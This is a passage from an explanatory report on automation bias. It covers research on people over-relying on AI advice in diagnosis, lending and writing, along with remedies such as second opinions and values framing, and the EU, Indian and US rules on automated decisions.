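There is little evidence that training helps. In the earlier Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 20 hours of training did not stop planted errors from lowering doctors' scores. Every doctor in both Pakistani trials had some training, so neither shows how much it helps. To find out, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of the doctors, then compare how often each half follows right and wrong advice.

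The content of the course probably matters a great deal. A course of warnings may lead people to reject good advice as well as bad. People who merely feel knowledgeable about AI tend to trust it more, so a course could also make its students more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes.

### Independent second opinions

A second opinion is informative only if it doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. Suppose two AI systems are each right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. A person should review the other 32%. If instead each system also makes three-quarters of the other's mistakes, they agree in 90% of cases but are right in only 83% of those, so their agreement is only slightly better evidence than either system's answer alone.

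People are poor at judging when agreement between assessments is evidence that advice is right. In the used-car experiment, one language model assessed the photographs and the technical data separately. Its overall advice was right in 75% of cases whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Participants still followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, while seeing them disagree did not change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

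The wider evidence on second opinions is mixed. Raees and Papangelis list them among the remedies that work, but Mishra and colleagues describe a study in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on the first AI whether it was right or wrong. The rating in Lahore may have worked better because it drew on three different models and showed doctors how much doubt was warranted. A patient can ask a second company's chatbot for free, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so agreement between the two chatbots isn't proof that they're right.

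### An experiment with Indians and Americans

Few researchers have tested a remedy on people who already rely heavily on AI. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) did so in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, with 73 Indians and 76 Americans. Participants wrote two short texts, such as a piece about a favourite food or a request to their boss for leave, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue their sentences. Before writing, three of the four groups saw a bar chart of the AI's "values", which were GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, including how important family and religion were in its life.

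| What participants saw before writing | Share of Indians' text written by AI | Share of Americans' text written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI's values | 51.0% | 21.9% |
| The AI's values | 35.7% | 11.3% |
| The AI's values, after answering the same questions themselves | 41.2% | 19.5% |
| The AI's values next to their own | 38.2% | 17.8% |

On average, people relied on the AI about 20% less when they saw the values. Across both countries, only the version in the second row had a statistically significant effect, reducing the AI's share from 36.4% to 23.8%. Even this result is less certain than it looks, because the test treated each person's two texts as if different people had written them.

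The experiment can't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong advice, because it concerned writing, and a suggestion about a favourite food can't be wrong in the way a diagnosis can. Gao and colleagues also found that most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart. Participants seem to have become warier of the AI in general, which is fine when writing a personal essay but could be harmful when using an accurate diagnostic tool. Still, the Indian participants cut the AI's share by at least as many percentage points as the Americans did, so heavy reliance can be reduced.

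### Remedies that assume a sceptical user

Many safeguards assume that people distrust AI and will object when it treats them badly, so they can backfire where people trust it. A fluent explanation gives someone who already thinks AI is infallible another reason to trust it. Someone who turned to an app to escape corrupt officials may expect a human reviewer to ask for a bribe too. That risk would be smaller if the reviewer never met applicants or learned their names.

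A right of appeal does not help a borrower who thinks she made a typing mistake, and it does little for one who knows the lender is wrong but depends on that lender for her next loan. Ramesh and colleagues add that Indian borrowers were often ashamed of bad experiences with loan apps, and so less likely to tell their friends or look for help.

Publishing information about a system has similar limits, because it puts no pressure on a lender unless people read it critically. In the United States and Britain, published audits of facial recognition led to campaigns and eventually to regulation. Ramesh and colleagues argue that this depended on an alert public, investigative journalists and supportive laws, which other countries may lack.

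### Proposals from research in India

Kapania and colleagues urged developers to stop treating trust and continued use as proof of success. Lenders could measure wrong refusals directly, without relying on complaints. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, then gives small loans to 200 of them at random, and 120 repay. About 60% of its refusals were probably mistakes, give or take 7 percentage points. The test leaves the other 80 borrowers with a debt they haven't repaid, so the lender should keep the loans very small and not report defaults to a credit bureau. A hospital could similarly ask doctors to re-read a random sample of the scans its AI had cleared.

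Ramesh and colleagues point out that designers usually ask how to make users trust AI more. They recommend that designers instead assume trust is already high, plan for failures with that in mind, and correct users' expectations regularly, not only when users first open the app. They also want public education to train citizens who can test and audit AI, as well as people who can build it.

Their most distinctive proposal is a collective channel for complaints, where borrowers can describe bad experiences anonymously. Their models include Turkopticon, a site where online workers rate the people who hire them, and Protibadi, a system for mobilising support against sexual harassment in Bangladesh. Anonymity makes complaining less shameful, and many complaints together can reveal a pattern that no single borrower could see. A woman who is refused a loan after getting a new phone number will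 probably blame herself. If 50 people report the same thing, it starts to look as if the lender is holding the debts of the numbers' previous owners against them.

Ramesh and colleagues don't test the idea. One weakness is that some of the people who complain will be bad risks whom the lender was right to refuse, and other borrowers can't tell which ones they are. Consumer groups would need access to the lender's data to check which complaints are justified, and Ramesh and colleagues want companies and governments to help build tools for these groups.

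They also propose that communities help decide what counts as harm. The risk of discrimination did not deter the borrowers they interviewed, who worried more about leaked data, gossip and damaged reputations. A lender that audited its app only for bias would miss these borrowers' greatest fears. But borrowers may not know that an algorithm is discriminating against them, so lenders should check for bias as well as the harms borrowers name.

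### European law

People who don't complain most need a law to protect them anyway. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When a lender relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene, but these safeguards protect her only if she uses them.

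In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a loan refusal. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision, but the court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also described Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. If they have the staff and find the case, data protection authorities can therefore act on behalf of people who blame themselves for a refusal.

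The court's 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerned a customer who was denied a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that people can demand an intelligible account of how a company used their data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome may be. Applicants can check such an explanation against what they know about themselves, but they will get one only if they ask.

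The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft by the member states had dropped the plan. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own. As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 still applies.

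Under a 2023 EU directive on consumer loans, a lender that refuses someone after an automated assessment must also tell them that the assessment was automated and that they can request a human assessment. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

Article 22 protects patients less, because a doctor who uses AI normally makes the final decision. The EU's AI Act covers such cases better. It classes credit scoring as high-risk, along with AI medical devices that need outside certification. Developers must design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits and override them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

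These duties apply whether or not a patient or borrower objects. However, awareness is a modest goal, as the trained doctors in Pakistan show. The Act does not require a bank to measure how many of the model's mistakes its reviewers catch, so approving everything could look like effective oversight on paper. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's part in certain decisions that harm them. They have to request the explanation, and the right covers credit scoring but not most medical devices.

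The duties for high-risk systems haven't started yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in an amendment adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

### Indian and American rules on lending

India's central bank first issued rules on digital lending in 2022 and revised them in 2025. Much of the protection they give borrowers is automatic. Lenders must state the full yearly cost of a loan before the borrower signs, pay the money straight into her bank account and let her cancel within a cooling-off period of at least a day. Their apps may not read her contact list or call log, which some lenders had used to shame borrowers in front of their friends.

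Lenders are also not allowed to raise a borrower's credit limit unless she asks. Ramesh and colleagues interviewed a man who kept "unlocking" higher limits, as in a video game, until he had loans from four apps at once.

The rules focus on costs, data and conduct, and much less on whether a lender's scoring is accurate. They also apply only to licensed lenders and their partners, so a borrower has to find out for herself whether an app is legal, for example by looking it up in the central bank's public directory. If a lender doesn't resolve a complaint within 30 days, she can take it to an ombudsman, but this too depends on her complaining first.

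In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses an applicant, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied the report, and she can get a free copy and dispute any errors.

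A notice like this might have helped the Indian woman who blamed her refusal on her own typing mistake. If it had cited a default she knew nothing about, she would have had a reason to suspect the lender's data instead. She would still have had to dispute the entry herself. A patient whom an AI wrongly clears gets no such notice, because nobody has refused her anything.
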